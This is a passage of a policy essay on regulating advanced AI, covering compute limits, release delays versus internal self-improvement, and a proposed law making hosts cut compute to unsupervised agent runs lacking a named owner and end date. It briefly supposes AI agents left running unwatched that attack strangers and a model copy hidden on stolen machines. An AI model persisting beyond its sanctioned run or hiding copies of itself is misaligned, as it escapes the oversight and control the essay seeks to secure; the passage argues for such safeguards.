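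ChinaTalk also considers direct restrictions, such as limits on compute or on using AI to automate AI research. These would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict automated research, but it rests on rough estimates of how much Chinese laboratories rely on American ones. It also has little bearing on release delays, which are the easiest to agree on. Delaying the release of a finished model doesn't slow the company's internal use of it, where self-improvement would happen.

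The case for binding limits is that a developer who lets an agent run unwatched gets the benefit of the research, while strangers may suffer an attack or have to clean up after it. Voluntary promises are also least reliable when they matter most, because a company that is running out of money has the strongest reason to cut its monitoring and is the most likely to leave agents behind.

For the four kinds of absence, the most useful laws would be fairly modest. A government could require every large unsupervised run to have a named owner and an end date, and require the host to stop supplying computing power if nobody renews the run. Such a law would not depend on a benchmark, and the duty to cut off the run would fall on the host, which would probably still be in business after the developer had gone. The law would do nothing about a copy hidden on stolen machines, which only chip licences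 or a police search could reach.
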